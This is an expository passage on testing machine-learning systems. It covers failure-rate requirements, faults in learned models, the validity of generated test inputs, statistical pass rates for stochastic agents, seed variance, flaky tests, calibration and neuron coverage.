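Pai's rule confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 pictures. The system therefore misses a sign only if the network misses it 7 or more times. If the network misses each picture independently with probability p, the chance of this is

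P(no alert) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i pictures out of 12. With p = 0.1, the result is about 0.5 in 10,000, well within the limit. The limit is reached at p = 0.124. Pai sets the requirement for the network at 0.1, so a model that is wrong about one picture in ten can be good enough for this system.

The independence assumption is doubtful, because the 12 pictures show the same sign from a moving aircraft. Suppose 1 sign in 100 is so faded that the network misses it in every picture, and the network misses about 9 per cent of pictures of the other signs. The overall miss rate is still about 10 per cent, but the system misses at least 1 sign in 100, which is 50 times the limit.

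Pai accepts that the pictures are not independent but defends assuming that they are as a way to set requirements. To check whether the finished system meets those requirements, engineers must use real sequences of pictures. That seems right, provided they test the alert as well as the network. In the faded-sign example, the network would pass a test of single pictures with a miss rate of 10 per cent. Pai also notes that the calculation leaves out false detections, which makes the requirements more lenient than they should be.

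This method differs from usual aviation practice, which sets failure rates for hardware but not for software. Regulators instead expect software developers to follow a rigorous process for finding and correcting mistakes, one that is stricter where a failure would do more harm. That approach assumes developers can correct the mistakes they find. Nobody can correct a network's wrong responses one by one, so Pai gives the network a tolerable failure rate, as engineers do for a component that wears out.

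### What is the fault when the code is correct?

A learned model can have a fault and still meet its target. In an earlier example, a bug in the training program paired one picture in fifty with its neighbour's label and lowered the reader's accuracy from 99 to 98.5 per cent, which still meets the bank's 98 per cent requirement.

The opposite case is harder to classify. Suppose the code and the labels are correct, but the reader takes barred sevens for 4s because the training pictures contained none. *Miscomputation in software* (2017), written partly as a dialogue, discusses a similar case, a bad translation by Google Translate. The speakers call it a *failure* when a program departs from its specification and a *mistake* when the specification was poorly thought out. One speaker argues that the bad translation was neither, because the translator correctly applied its learning algorithm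 to unsuitable data. Another replies that the real specification must have been to translate accurately, which meets the objection that "translate accurately" is more of a marketing slogan than a specification. To count the data as something that can be wrong, developers also need a specification for the data.

Morovati and colleagues accept that the data or a software library can be at fault, but their collection of 100 reproducible bugs contains only bugs in program code. Even these bugs are hard to test for, since the developers' own tests could confirm the repair for only 13.3 per cent of those taken from GitHub.

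A later study by the same group, *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023), examined 386 reported issues in 40 open-source systems. Nearly half of the genuine bugs affected a machine-learning component, and these took more work to fix than the others. The study concludes that such components are more error-prone. Whether this follows depends on how much of each system they make up, since a component that is half of a system might be expected to contain half of its bugs. The study also concentrated on program code, so it provides little evidence about models that misread inputs after correct training.

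The usual definition of a fault as the cause of an error can cover such cases. Delseny and colleagues use a version that includes a "hypothesized cause". The lack of barred sevens in the training data can be a fault in this sense, even though no line of code and no label is wrong. Engineers can test the hypothesis by adding barred sevens, retraining the model and checking whether it now reads them correctly.

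To form such hypotheses, engineers group the errors. Kästner recommends measuring accuracy separately on *slices*, which are subsets of the test data that share some property, such as the patient's age or the type of scanner. Suppose the 10,000 test digits include 50 barred sevens, and the reader gets 40 of them wrong. The error rate is 80 per cent on this slice and 0.6 per cent on the other 9,950 digits. The 100 misreadings might then divide as follows:

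| Group | Misreadings | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Barred sevens | 40 | No examples in the training data |
| Strokes that could be a 1 or a 7 | 30 | The picture does not contain the answer |
| Everything else | 30 | Unknown |

The 40 misread sevens are 40 failures by the strictest definition, but they probably result from a single fault. The reader would still meet the overall target of 98 per cent if it misread every barred seven, so meeting that target does not rule out the fault. A bank with many customers who write barred sevens could set a separate target for that slice. Kästner warns, however, that accuracy figures for very small slices may be unreliable, and this one has only 50 pictures.

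Fixing a fault in a learned model can cause new errors. Correcting the tax function's threshold changes the results only for the incomes that the mistake affected. A neural network uses the same weights to read every digit, so retraining it on barred sevens may change how it reads other digits. Suppose the retrained model reads 36 of the 40 misread sevens correctly but now mistakes 12 ordinary 4s for 7s. The number of errors falls from 100 to 76, and accuracy rises to 99.24 per cent.

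Engineers working on ordinary software commonly rerun all the old tests after each change and reject the change if any test that used to pass now fails. Here that rule would reject the better model because of the 12 new errors. If the engineers compared only overall accuracy, they would accept the model but overlook the customers who write ordinary 4s. Kästner describes a fictional transcription company where every problem the engineers fix brings up three new ones. The story doesn't show how often this happens, but it illustrates what an engineer may face when neither rule is satisfactory.

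### Are requirements the missing piece?

Kästner thinks these difficulties come from the lack of a specification, not from statistical noise. Software engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks whether a program meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks whether it meets the user's needs. A program that computes the next date in the Gregorian calendar may pass verification and still be useless to a customer who wanted the Hebrew calendar.

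Kästner compares training a model to finding out what a customer wants. A requirements engineer interviews people and infers rules that suit them, and a learning algorithm infers rules from examples. The trained model is then comparable to a specification, and turning it into running software is the easy part. If the reader takes a barred seven for a 4, the software has followed the learned rules correctly, but those rules do not fit the bank's needs. On this view, testing the reader is validation, and Kästner recommends avoiding the term "model bug".

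One objection is that the contrast with ordinary software is too sharp. Surfing Complexity's *Model error* (2025) argues that all software relies on incomplete models of the world and is just as vulnerable to errors in them. For example, a tax program may assume that everyone has one employer and compute the wrong tax for people with two. This is a fair point about where errors come from, but a programmer who learns of the second employer can usually write the missing rule, whereas nobody can write down the rule for reading digits.

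Pai's method suggests a different objection. Engineers can verify the requirement that the network's miss rate be at most 10 per cent if they have labelled pictures from the right conditions. A learned model can therefore have a specification for its behaviour over many inputs, even if it has none for each input. Kästner would presumably call this a measure of fit, but in practice a buyer can write a maximum miss rate into a contract and refuse a model that exceeds it.

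Treating the model as a specification also means that the software can't be wrong, because the model defines what the software should do. Kästner avoids this problem by judging the model against the user's needs, but someone then has to establish those needs in enough detail to settle disputes. The bank may want accurate readings, little checking by the clerk and equal service for customers who cross their sevens, and these aims can conflict. *From Failure to Alignment A Requirements Engineering Framework for Machine Learning* (2026) says that developers still lack a systematic process for working out such requirements.

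Better requirements would settle many arguments about which wrong outputs matter, but they would not replace the search for faults. The training program that mixes up labels needs repair even if the bank is satisfied with the result, because the same bug could do more damage the next time somebody trains a model.

### Do wrong answers to artificial inputs count?

Many testing tools create new inputs, usually by altering a picture with a known label and assuming that the label still applies. They report a misbehaviour whenever the model's answer differs from the expected one. Before counting this as a failure, testers should know whether the altered picture is a reasonable input and whether its label is still right.

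An ordinary program can reject an unreasonable input, as a square-root function does when it raises an error for a negative number. But a digit reader accepts any picture of the right size, so it will return a digit for a picture of a car. Any digit is wrong here, and the fault seems to lie in the system that let the picture reach the digit reader. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) therefore defines a valid input as one to which a human expert can confidently assign a label from the model's intended domain.

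They tested five generators on classifiers for handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and everyday objects. Each generator had to alter pictures of one class, such as the digit 5, until the classifier gave a different answer. Two people then labelled each picture or marked it as invalid, and 220 people took part in all. Riccio and Tonella left out the pictures on which the two disagreed about validity. The results for digits and house numbers were:

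| Generator | What it alters | Handwritten digits: valid | Of these, label kept | House numbers: valid | Of these, label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | A generative model's internal code | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | A generative model's early layers | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
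| DeepJanus | A line drawing of the digit | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

On average, only 38 per cent of the valid house numbers kept their label. Sinvad produced convincing house numbers, but few were still 5s. When it turned a 5 into a 1 and the classifier correctly labelled the image 1, Sinvad still reported an error. Of the 100 house-number misclassifications it reported, at most about 6 were errors according to the human labels.

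The figures come from a small experiment, with one class per dataset and only 20 pictures per generator for everyday objects. For house numbers, people disagreed about whether roughly a quarter to a third of the pictures were valid. Leaving these out probably makes the generators look better, since a picture that two people disagree about is unlikely to be a clear example of anything.

Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators. Each uses a second network, trained to reconstruct the training pictures, and rejects inputs that this network reconstructs badly. The validators agreed with people 78 per cent of the time. One of them rejected 59 of 99 altered digits that people considered valid, apparently because the background was no longer fully black. Both accepted every picture of everyday objects, including some that people saw as incoherent patches. The validators measured resemblance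 to the training data, which is a poor guide to whether a person can recognise a digit.

Newer generators use *diffusion models*, which create a picture by gradually removing noise. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) compared them with two older kinds of generative model on five classification tasks, with 364 human assessors. On complex pictures, diffusion models produced up to 80 per cent more inputs that were valid and kept their label. *DILLEMA* (2025) combines a diffusion model with language models, and people judged that 299 of 300 pictures it altered had kept their label.

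That result is less directly comparable with the earlier one than it seems, because *DILLEMA* sampled from all its generated pictures, while Riccio and Tonella looked only at those the classifier got "wrong". A picture that no longer matches its label is especially likely to end up in the second kind of sample. If a classifier gave unexpected answers to 10 of the 300 pictures, one such mismatch could account for a tenth of its reported failures. *DILLEMA* also did less well on details of driving scenes. Pedestrians were still present in 11 of the 13 cases on which people agreed. Thirteen cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that a generator can remove pedestrians, which a driving system must detect.

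Researchers also disagree about whether a valid picture must look real. Riccio and Tonella separate validity from realism, so a recognisable but odd-looking dog is a valid input for an animal classifier. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) says that cartoon-like pictures are arguably not valid tests, even if people can still identify the object. If people are unsure about a high share of a generator's pictures, the paper also takes this as a sign that the generator has left the valid domain. That second criterion could be too strict for the cheque reader, because real customers write ambiguous digits and the bank needs to know whether the model sends those digits to the clerk.

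Realism matters most for *adversarial* changes, which are small alterations calculated to make a model give a wrong answer. People may not notice them, so the label is usually still right. In the study of the five generators, DLFuzz made such changes, and almost all of its handwritten 5s were still 5s. By the strictest definition, the classifier's answers to them were failures. But such pixel patterns hardly ever arise by accident, and Riccio and Tonella consider them more relevant to security testing than to testing whether a model does its normal job.

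Pai regards a model's fragility under such changes as a gap in the requirements. Developers of conventional aircraft software must already consider abnormal inputs, and Pai wants developers of learned models to include them when describing the operating conditions. Whether an altered digit belongs in the bank's requirements then depends on who can submit it. If a clerk scans every cheque at a counter, a pattern that exists only in a digital file may never reach the model. If customers upload their own pictures, a fraudster can look for an alteration that turns a 1 into a 7 and use it repeatedly, even if honest customers would rarely submit one like it.

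## When does a random or probabilistic result count as a failure?

The digit reader returns the same digit every time it receives the same picture, so a tester who repeats a failed test will see it fail again. But an agent built on a language model may act differently on two runs of the same task, because the model usually draws each word at random from the likely candidates. A training program may produce a different model each time engineers run it, even from the same data. And some models return a probability, such as an 80 per cent chance of rain, which one day's weather cannot prove wrong.

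### Pass rates and the inconclusive verdict

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a hypothetical customer-support agent that sends 93 per cent of messages to the right department on Monday. By Wednesday, the supplier has updated the agent's language model without notice, and the figure has fallen to 71 per cent. A single test message would probably not reveal the change, because the agent would still handle it correctly about seven times in ten.

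The tester therefore has to estimate a *pass rate*, the probability that a run produces an acceptable output, and compare it with a threshold, the lowest pass rate that is good enough. If 45 of 50 runs succeed, the observed rate is 90 per cent, but the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. A 95 per cent *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 experiments. Bhardwaj uses the Wilson interval, whose ends are

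[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where n is the number of runs, p̂ is the share that succeeded, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence.

The verdict is *pass* if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, *fail* if the whole interval is below it, and *inconclusive* if the threshold lies inside. With a threshold of 85 per cent, the results are:

| Successful runs | Observed rate | 95 per cent interval | Verdict |
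|---|---|---|---|
| 37 of 50 | 74% | 60.4% to 84.1% | Fail |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 179 of 200 | 89.5% | 84.5% to 93.0% | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

The last agent only just passes, and one more failed run would have made its result inconclusive.

When there are few runs, this procedure fails many good agents. With 50 runs, an agent needs at least 48 successes to pass, and one with a true success rate of 90 per cent passes only about one time in nine. This strictness also means that an agent whose true rate is just under 85 per cent has only a 1.4 per cent chance of passing. If a language model grades the outputs, all these rates reflect the grader's mistakes as well as the agent's performance.

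The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that the pass rate stays the same. *Flaky* tests, which can both pass and fail on the same version of a program, don't always meet these assumptions. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) distinguishes tests that are flaky because of chance from tests that are flaky because an earlier run left something behind. If an agent books the last seat on a flight in its first run, every later run may fail for that reason, and a hundred runs would reveal little more than two would. Restoring the same starting state before each run, for example by copying the whole virtual machine, prevents this problem.

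Repeated runs of one task also provide no information about other tasks. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks ten times each and succeeds in 90 of the 100 runs. The interval in the table would be roughly right for these ten tasks if the agent had the same chance of success on each. It would be much too narrow for tasks of this kind in general, because the tester has sampled only ten of them.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

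A 90 per cent success rate can describe very different agents, depending on whether it means succeeding at least once in k runs or succeeding in all of them. If an agent completes a task with probability p and its runs are independent, the probability of at least one success in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the probability of success in every run is pᵏ. When p is 0.5 and there are ten runs, these probabilities are 99.9 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

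Compare an agent that has a 90 per cent chance on each of ten tasks with one that always completes nine of them and never completes the tenth:

| | 90 per cent chance on every task | Nine tasks always, one never |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks completed at least once in ten runs | almost 100% | 90% |
| Tasks completed in all ten runs | about 35% | 90% |

A programmer who can check ten suggested repairs and keep one that works might prefer the first agent. An airline whose agent changes each customer's booking once, without anyone checking the change, would probably prefer the second agent and avoid using it for the tenth task.

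Success at least once is also the right measure of whether a model can do something dangerous at all. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that one success in many attempts indicates a different level of capability from consistent failure. But a developer who advertises such a score as reliability misleads customers, because almost any agent that sometimes succeeds can score close to 100 per cent with enough attempts.

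### Stopping when the result looks good

Repeated runs can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that running each of 50 tests 100 times would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for a complex agent that uses $5 to $15 of computing per run. Testers therefore have good reason to check results as they arrive and stop early.

The usual confidence interval is valid only if the tester chooses the number of runs in advance. An agent with a true success rate just under 85 per cent has a 1.4 per cent chance of passing in one batch of 50 runs. If the tester discards each failed batch and runs another, up to ten batches in total, the chance of a pass rises to about 13 per cent.

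Adding new runs to the old ones and checking the result again also inflates the error rate. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, studied this problem in A/B tests, in which a website shows two versions of a page to different visitors. Analysts usually compare the versions with a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the versions are in fact equally good, and declare a winner if it is below 0.05. In one commercial test both versions were the same page, yet the result on the dashboard crossed the 0.05 threshold, and anyone watching could have stopped there and announced an improvement. Johari and colleagues report that constant checking can more than double the rate of false alarms over 10,000 visitors. With no limit on the number of visitors, a false alarm is certain eventually.

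Sequential tests allow early stopping by requiring stronger evidence. Many use a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how many times more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under a second. If the second hypothesis is true, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays a fair game. The gambler's average wealth stays at £1, so the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. A tester who rejects the second hypothesis only when the ratio reaches 20 will wrongly reject it at most 5 per cent of the time, however often they check the results.

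Johari and colleagues average this ratio over many possible sizes of difference, because nobody knows the true one, and convert it into a p-value that is valid whenever the analyst stops. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) tested a method of this kind on simulated survey data with no real effect, checking the results after every ten respondents from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary p-values produced far too many false positives, but the sequential method kept the false positive rate below 5 per cent. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends this approach to auditors who also choose each new test based on earlier results, as when searching for a model's worst behaviour.

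Bhardwaj uses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. The tester picks a good pass rate and a bad one, say 90 and 80 per cent, and keeps a running score that starts at zero. A failed run is twice as likely at the bad rate, so it adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.69. A successful run subtracts ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.12. The agent fails the test if the score reaches 2.89 and passes if it falls to −2.25. These limits give a 90 per cent agent about a 5 per cent chance of failing and an 80 per cent agent about a 10 per cent chance of passing. An agent that succeeds on every run passes after 20 runs.

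Bhardwaj's worked example gives an average of 52 runs for the good agent and 34 for the bad one, but the paper's formulas give about 54 for both. That is still about half the roughly 100 runs a fixed-size test would need for the same error rates.

A pass in Wald's test is weaker than a pass based on the confidence interval, because the test only chooses between the two rates. An agent with a true rate of 85 per cent passes about half the time.

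Pilditch's method stops testing when the estimate is precise enough, whether the score is good or bad. By default, it uses a 97 per cent credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. A tester might choose to stop once this interval is less than 5 percentage points wide. In nine trial evaluations of about 2,000 planned runs each, the rule would have saved 57 to 97 per cent of the runs and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

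Precision does depend somewhat on the score, though, because intervals are narrower near 0 and 100 per cent. An early streak of failures could therefore end the test before a rare success appears. To guard against this, Pilditch makes the rule five times stricter when the estimated success rate is below 1 per cent. The rule has no such safeguard near 100 per cent, where an early streak of successes could hide rare failures. A tester looking for rare failures could get the same protection by recording each failure as 1 and each success as 0.

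Running many tests creates much the same problem as looking at the results many times. If an acceptable agent has a 5 per cent chance of failing each of 50 independent tests, it has a 92 per cent chance of failing at least one. Bhardwaj's framework handles this with the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest of the 50 p-values to be at most 0.05/50, the next at most 0.05/49, and so on. The correction prevents most false alarms but makes real failures harder to detect.

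Bhardwaj's rule for comparing a new version of an agent with the old one reports a failure only if the p-value is below 0.05 and the observed drop is at least δ, the smallest drop that matters in practice. When the true drop is δ, chance makes the observed drop smaller than δ about half the time, and the rule then reports no failure. Bhardwaj's claim that, with enough runs, the rule detects a true drop of δ with a chosen probability such as 90 per cent therefore can't be right. A tester who wants to catch drops of 10 points reliably would have to set δ below 10 points.

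### Training the same model twice

Training noise also affects comparisons between models when engineers change the data or the training method. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained language models to reason in Greek and built several new sets of training data to raise their scores. They then retrained one configuration, changing only the *random seed*, a number that fixes the program's random choices, here the starting values of the added weights and the order of the training examples. With three seeds, the scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent. This 7.7-point spread was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured.

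They then calculated how many seeds a fair comparison would need. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation σ, detecting a difference Δ with 90 per cent probability at the 5 per cent level takes about

n = 2 [(1.96 + 1.28) σ / Δ]²

training runs for each of the two methods. With σ at 4.4 points, this is 11 runs for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and 40 runs for an effect of 3.2 points. They could not afford either.

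Three runs are too few to measure σ well. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that roughly one run in three goes wrong, but one bad run in three is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 6 to 79 per cent by the Wilson formula. The low run scored 35.6 per cent on logic, compared with 56.2 and 54.0 for the others, and left out the requested answer line in 41 per cent of responses, compared with 10 and 3 per cent.

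A far larger experiment found that seeds make little real difference. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained an image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. Its average accuracy on 10,000 test images was 94.42 per cent, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of the runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their good scores were almost entirely due to luck.

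Individual pictures behaved like independent biased coins. One picture was classified correctly in 36.2 per cent of the runs and another in 60.7 per cent. If these results were independent, both pictures would be classified correctly in 21.97 per cent of the runs, and the actual figure was 21.83 per cent.

Jordan traces this noise to a regularity across runs. Of the pictures that 70 per cent of runs classify as cats, about 70 per cent are cats. When there are only two classes, this means that two runs disagree about as often as each is wrong. If the error rate is e and the test set has n pictures, the standard deviation of the score between seeds is then about √(e/(2n)). For an error rate of 5 per cent and 10,000 pictures, this is 0.16 percentage points. An engineer can calculate it without retraining the model.

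The two studies are compatible, because Jordan found exceptions when training was unstable or the test data differed from the training data. Fine-tuning, in which engineers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset, seems especially prone to instability. Jordan found real differences in quality between fine-tuning runs of the language model BERT-Large, but few between runs of a smaller version. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), ten fine-tuning runs of a similar model, RoBERTa, had an average accuracy of 69.7 per cent on one dataset, with a standard deviation of 13.9 points. Training from scratch can be steadier. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten seeds for each of five sizes of language model and found training largely stable.

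Whether a bad seed counts as a failure depends on what is being tested. A bank that buys one finished digit reader needs to know how well that reader works, and results from other seeds don't matter. If the bank retrains its reader every month, it also needs to know how often training goes wrong, which it can't learn from a single good model. Choosing the best of many runs is a reasonable precaution when some runs are really worse. In Jordan's stable case it only makes the score misleading, because the best of 20 runs would typically score about 0.3 points above average on the test set but be hardly any better on new pictures.

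### Flaky tests in machine-learning projects

Developers often test a training program by training a small model and checking that its score is above some limit. Because the score varies between runs, such a test can fail when the code is correct. Tests that can both pass and fail on the same code are called flaky, and they are uncommon in ordinary software. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) found that 0.86 per cent of the tests it examined were flaky.

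Dutta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications*, examined 75 reports and repairs of flaky tests in 20 projects. Randomness in the algorithm caused 45 of them. The developers' most common response was to change the test's limit, which they did in 15 of 79 repairs. For example, one test required a model's accuracy on deliberately altered digits to stay below 0.06, but the accuracy sometimes exceeded that, so the developers raised the limit to 0.07. In another 10 repairs, developers removed or disabled the test.

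In 12 repairs, the developers fixed the random seed to make the test give the same result every time. One of these tests had checked that a model's error went down during training, but after the repair it checked that the error was exactly 0.18085284531116486. This test no longer fails at random, but a harmless change to the order of the calculations can make it fail. It also exercises only one sequence of random choices, so it misses any bug that only a different sequence would trigger. Dutta, Arunachalam and Misailovic (2022), in *To Seed or Not to Seed?*, found 461 tests in 114 projects that fail without a fixed seed, and they consider fixed seeds a workaround at best.

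It is more systematic to measure how much the result varies and choose the limit accordingly. *FLEX* (Dutta, Shi and Misailovic, 2021) describes a test that compares a program's random samples with the distribution they should follow, and passes if a measure of the difference is below 0.1. The test failed in 17 of 500 runs on unchanged code, or 3.4 per cent. A project with 20 independent tests that each failed at this rate would see at least one false alarm in about half of its test runs.

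FLEX used 100 runs to estimate how the largest values are distributed and proposed a limit of 0.2, which the program should exceed only once in 1,000 runs. Another million runs confirmed the estimate, and the developers accepted the change. FLEX proposed repairs for 28 of 35 flaky tests. Dutta and colleagues submitted 19 of these repairs, and developers had accepted 9 and rejected 6 when the paper appeared.

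FLEX assumes that the current code is correct, like the tester who used the tax function's own output as the expected value. If a bug already makes the samples worse, it will set a limit that the faulty program can meet.

Some developers keep the same limit but rerun a failed test, accepting the program if it passes the second time. A test with a 3.4 per cent false-alarm rate then fails a correct program only about 0.1 per cent of the time. But a bug that makes the test fail in half of all runs goes undetected 75 per cent of the time instead of 50, because the program has to pass only once in two tries.

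Random tests need not be flaky if developers choose the limits carefully. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026) tested programs that calculate with probability distributions, using checks that could in theory fail by chance. Only 6 of the 123 tests were flaky in practice. Complex models seemed to cause more flakiness than any particular kind of check.

### When the output is a probability

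If a weather model gives an 80 per cent chance of rain, a dry day doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because dry days should follow one in five such forecasts. A single event can refute only a forecast of 0 or 100 per cent.

Many forecasts can be tested together. For 100 independent forecasts of an 80 per cent chance of rain, the expected number of rainy days is 80, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 4. If it rains on only 70 of those days, that is 2.5 standard deviations below expectation. If the model's probabilities were right, it would rain on 70 or fewer days only about 1 per cent of the time, so the result is good evidence against the model. The evidence would be weaker if the 100 forecasts were for neighbouring towns on the same few days, because one unexpected dry spell could affect most of them at once.

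A model is *calibrated* if events it gives a probability p happen in a share p of cases. Jordan found this property across many training runs, but here a single model's probabilities must have it. Neural networks are often overconfident. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) explains that once a large network has memorised its training data, training can still reduce its measured error by enlarging the weights, which pushes its probabilities closer to 100 per cent. Its probabilities on new inputs rise too, even though it still gets some of those inputs wrong.

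To measure calibration, testers usually sort the predictions into bins by their stated confidence. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. For the 100 rain forecasts it is |0.70 − 0.80|, or 10 percentage points.

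The calibration error depends heavily on how the confidence scores are binned. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 60 per cent confidence and another 100 with 80 per cent confidence, and gets 70 right in each group. If one bin covers everything from 50 to 100 per cent, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 70 per cent, so the calibration error is zero. If each group has its own bin, the error is 10 percentage points.

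Very small bins cause the opposite problem. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 80 per cent confidence to every answer and the tester divides the answers at random into bins of ten, the gap in each bin will average almost 10 points by chance alone. In bins of 1,000, it will average about 1 point. A calibration error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of bins and the number of predictions in each.

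The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If events happen at a rate q and the model always forecasts p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for a wrong probability, and the second is the uncertainty that remains even if p is right. If it rains on 70 days in 100, a forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.22 and a forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.21. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

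The Brier score also rewards a model for telling cases apart, which calibration does not measure. A model that forecasts 70 per cent every day in a place where it rains on 70 per cent of days is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Another model might forecast 95 per cent on 60 of the 100 days and 32.5 per cent on the other 40. If it is also calibrated, its Brier score is about 0.12, which is better than the first model's 0.21.

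With language models, the tester must first decide which probability to test. The model gives a probability to each possible next word, and it can also write "I am 80 per cent sure" when asked. These numbers may differ. The probability of one exact wording is also not the probability that the answer is right, since a correct answer can be worded in many ways. The tester also needs a grader to decide which answers were right, and if the grader marks correct answers as wrong, a calibrated model will look overconfident.

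### Who chooses the threshold?

Statistics can show whether a pass rate is above 85 per cent but not whether 85 per cent is enough. Dutta, Shi and Misailovic observe that developers typically choose limits by intuition and experience with the code. Bhardwaj's framework leaves the threshold and the tolerated error rates to the user. Most statistical tools also leave these choices to the user, including the choice to accept the default settings.

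A limit based on harm is easier to defend. For the aircraft sign detector, Pai derived a miss rate for the network from how often pilots could tolerate a faulty alert. The bank could similarly base a limit on costs. If a misread digit costs it £20 on average and a clerk's check costs 50p, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a misreading is above 2.5 per cent.

That rule works only if the reader's probabilities are calibrated. If the reader assigns 98 per cent confidence to some digits but gets only 95 per cent of them right, the bank will accept those digits unchecked and lose £1 on each, on average, to save 50p. The calculation also leaves out harm to other people, such as a customer whose rent payment bounces, so customers might reasonably want a stricter limit than the bank would choose.

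A test result can also be inconclusive. If a supplier's agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, for example, the result doesn't show whether its true pass rate is above or below a required 85 per cent. More runs may settle the question, but it could take thousands if the true rate is very close to the threshold. The contract should therefore specify whether the supplier has to show that the agent meets the threshold or the buyer has to show that it doesn't, and who pays for the extra runs.

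## Does activating more of a neural network make a test more thorough?

The bank also needs to know whether its test pictures are varied enough. Code coverage does not help, because a digit reader runs almost all of its code on every picture. In most of the networks Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input ran all of the code but activated fewer than 10 per cent of the *neurons*, the small computing units that make up a network. They proposed counting activated neurons instead, a measure called *neuron coverage*, and other researchers have since developed many variants of it.

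### From lines of code to neurons

Neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and applies a simple function, often ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. A neuron that outputs zero has no effect on the next layer, much as a skipped line of code has none on a program's result.

Pei and colleagues explain the need for coverage with a program that fails on only one of about four billion possible inputs. Random tests will almost certainly miss that input, but a coverage report will show that no test has run the faulty branch. They give a parallel example of a neural network that distinguishes faces from cars, in which one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. If the network mistakes a face with a red nose for a car, testers are unlikely to notice unless they try such a face, such as a clown's.

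The clown is a good example of a rare input, but neuron coverage would not reveal that it is missing from the test set. An ordinary face activates the nose neuron and a red car activates the red neuron, so those two pictures cover both neurons without the clown.

The measure itself is simple. For a test set T and a threshold t, it is

NC(T, t) = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one test in T) / (number of neurons)

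The outputs are usually first rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each layer. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the calculation with a network of five hidden neurons and one output neuron. On the example input, four of the six neurons have a scaled output above 0, so coverage at a threshold of 0 is 4/6, or 67 per cent. Only one exceeds 0.75, so coverage at that threshold is 1/6, or 17 per cent.

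The formula quoted from the original proposal has a "for all" sign, which would count only neurons that exceed the threshold on every test. Coverage would then fall whenever a new test left a covered neuron inactive. The sign is presumably a mistake, and later papers use "at least one" instead.

An early objection was that as few as 25 images can bring neuron coverage close to its maximum. But coverage depends heavily on the threshold. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured it for eight networks with sets of 100 images. At a threshold of 0, the images activated 86 per cent of the neurons on average, and 96 per cent in one small digit-recognition network. The average fell to 23 per cent at a threshold of 0.2, 5 per cent at 0.5 and 1 per cent at 0.75. A tester can therefore make the same images look almost exhaustive or almost useless by changing the threshold, for which the definition of neuron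 coverage gives no correct value.

### Finer ways of counting

In 2018, a project called DeepGauge introduced several measures that use the training data as a reference. Suppose a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 10 on the training pictures, and four test pictures give outputs of 1, 3, 3.5 and 12:

| Measure | What the tests have to cover | Result for this neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, with a threshold of 5 | Outputs above the threshold | 1 of 1 |
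| k-multisection coverage, with k = 5 | Five equal sections of the training range | 2 of 5 |
| Boundary coverage | The regions below and above the training range | 1 of 2 |
| Strong activation coverage | The region above the training range | 1 of 1 |

A network's score is the share of these targets that the tests cover. Some targets may be impossible to reach. For example, a ReLU neuron never outputs less than 0, so if its lowest training output is 0, no test can cover its lower boundary region.

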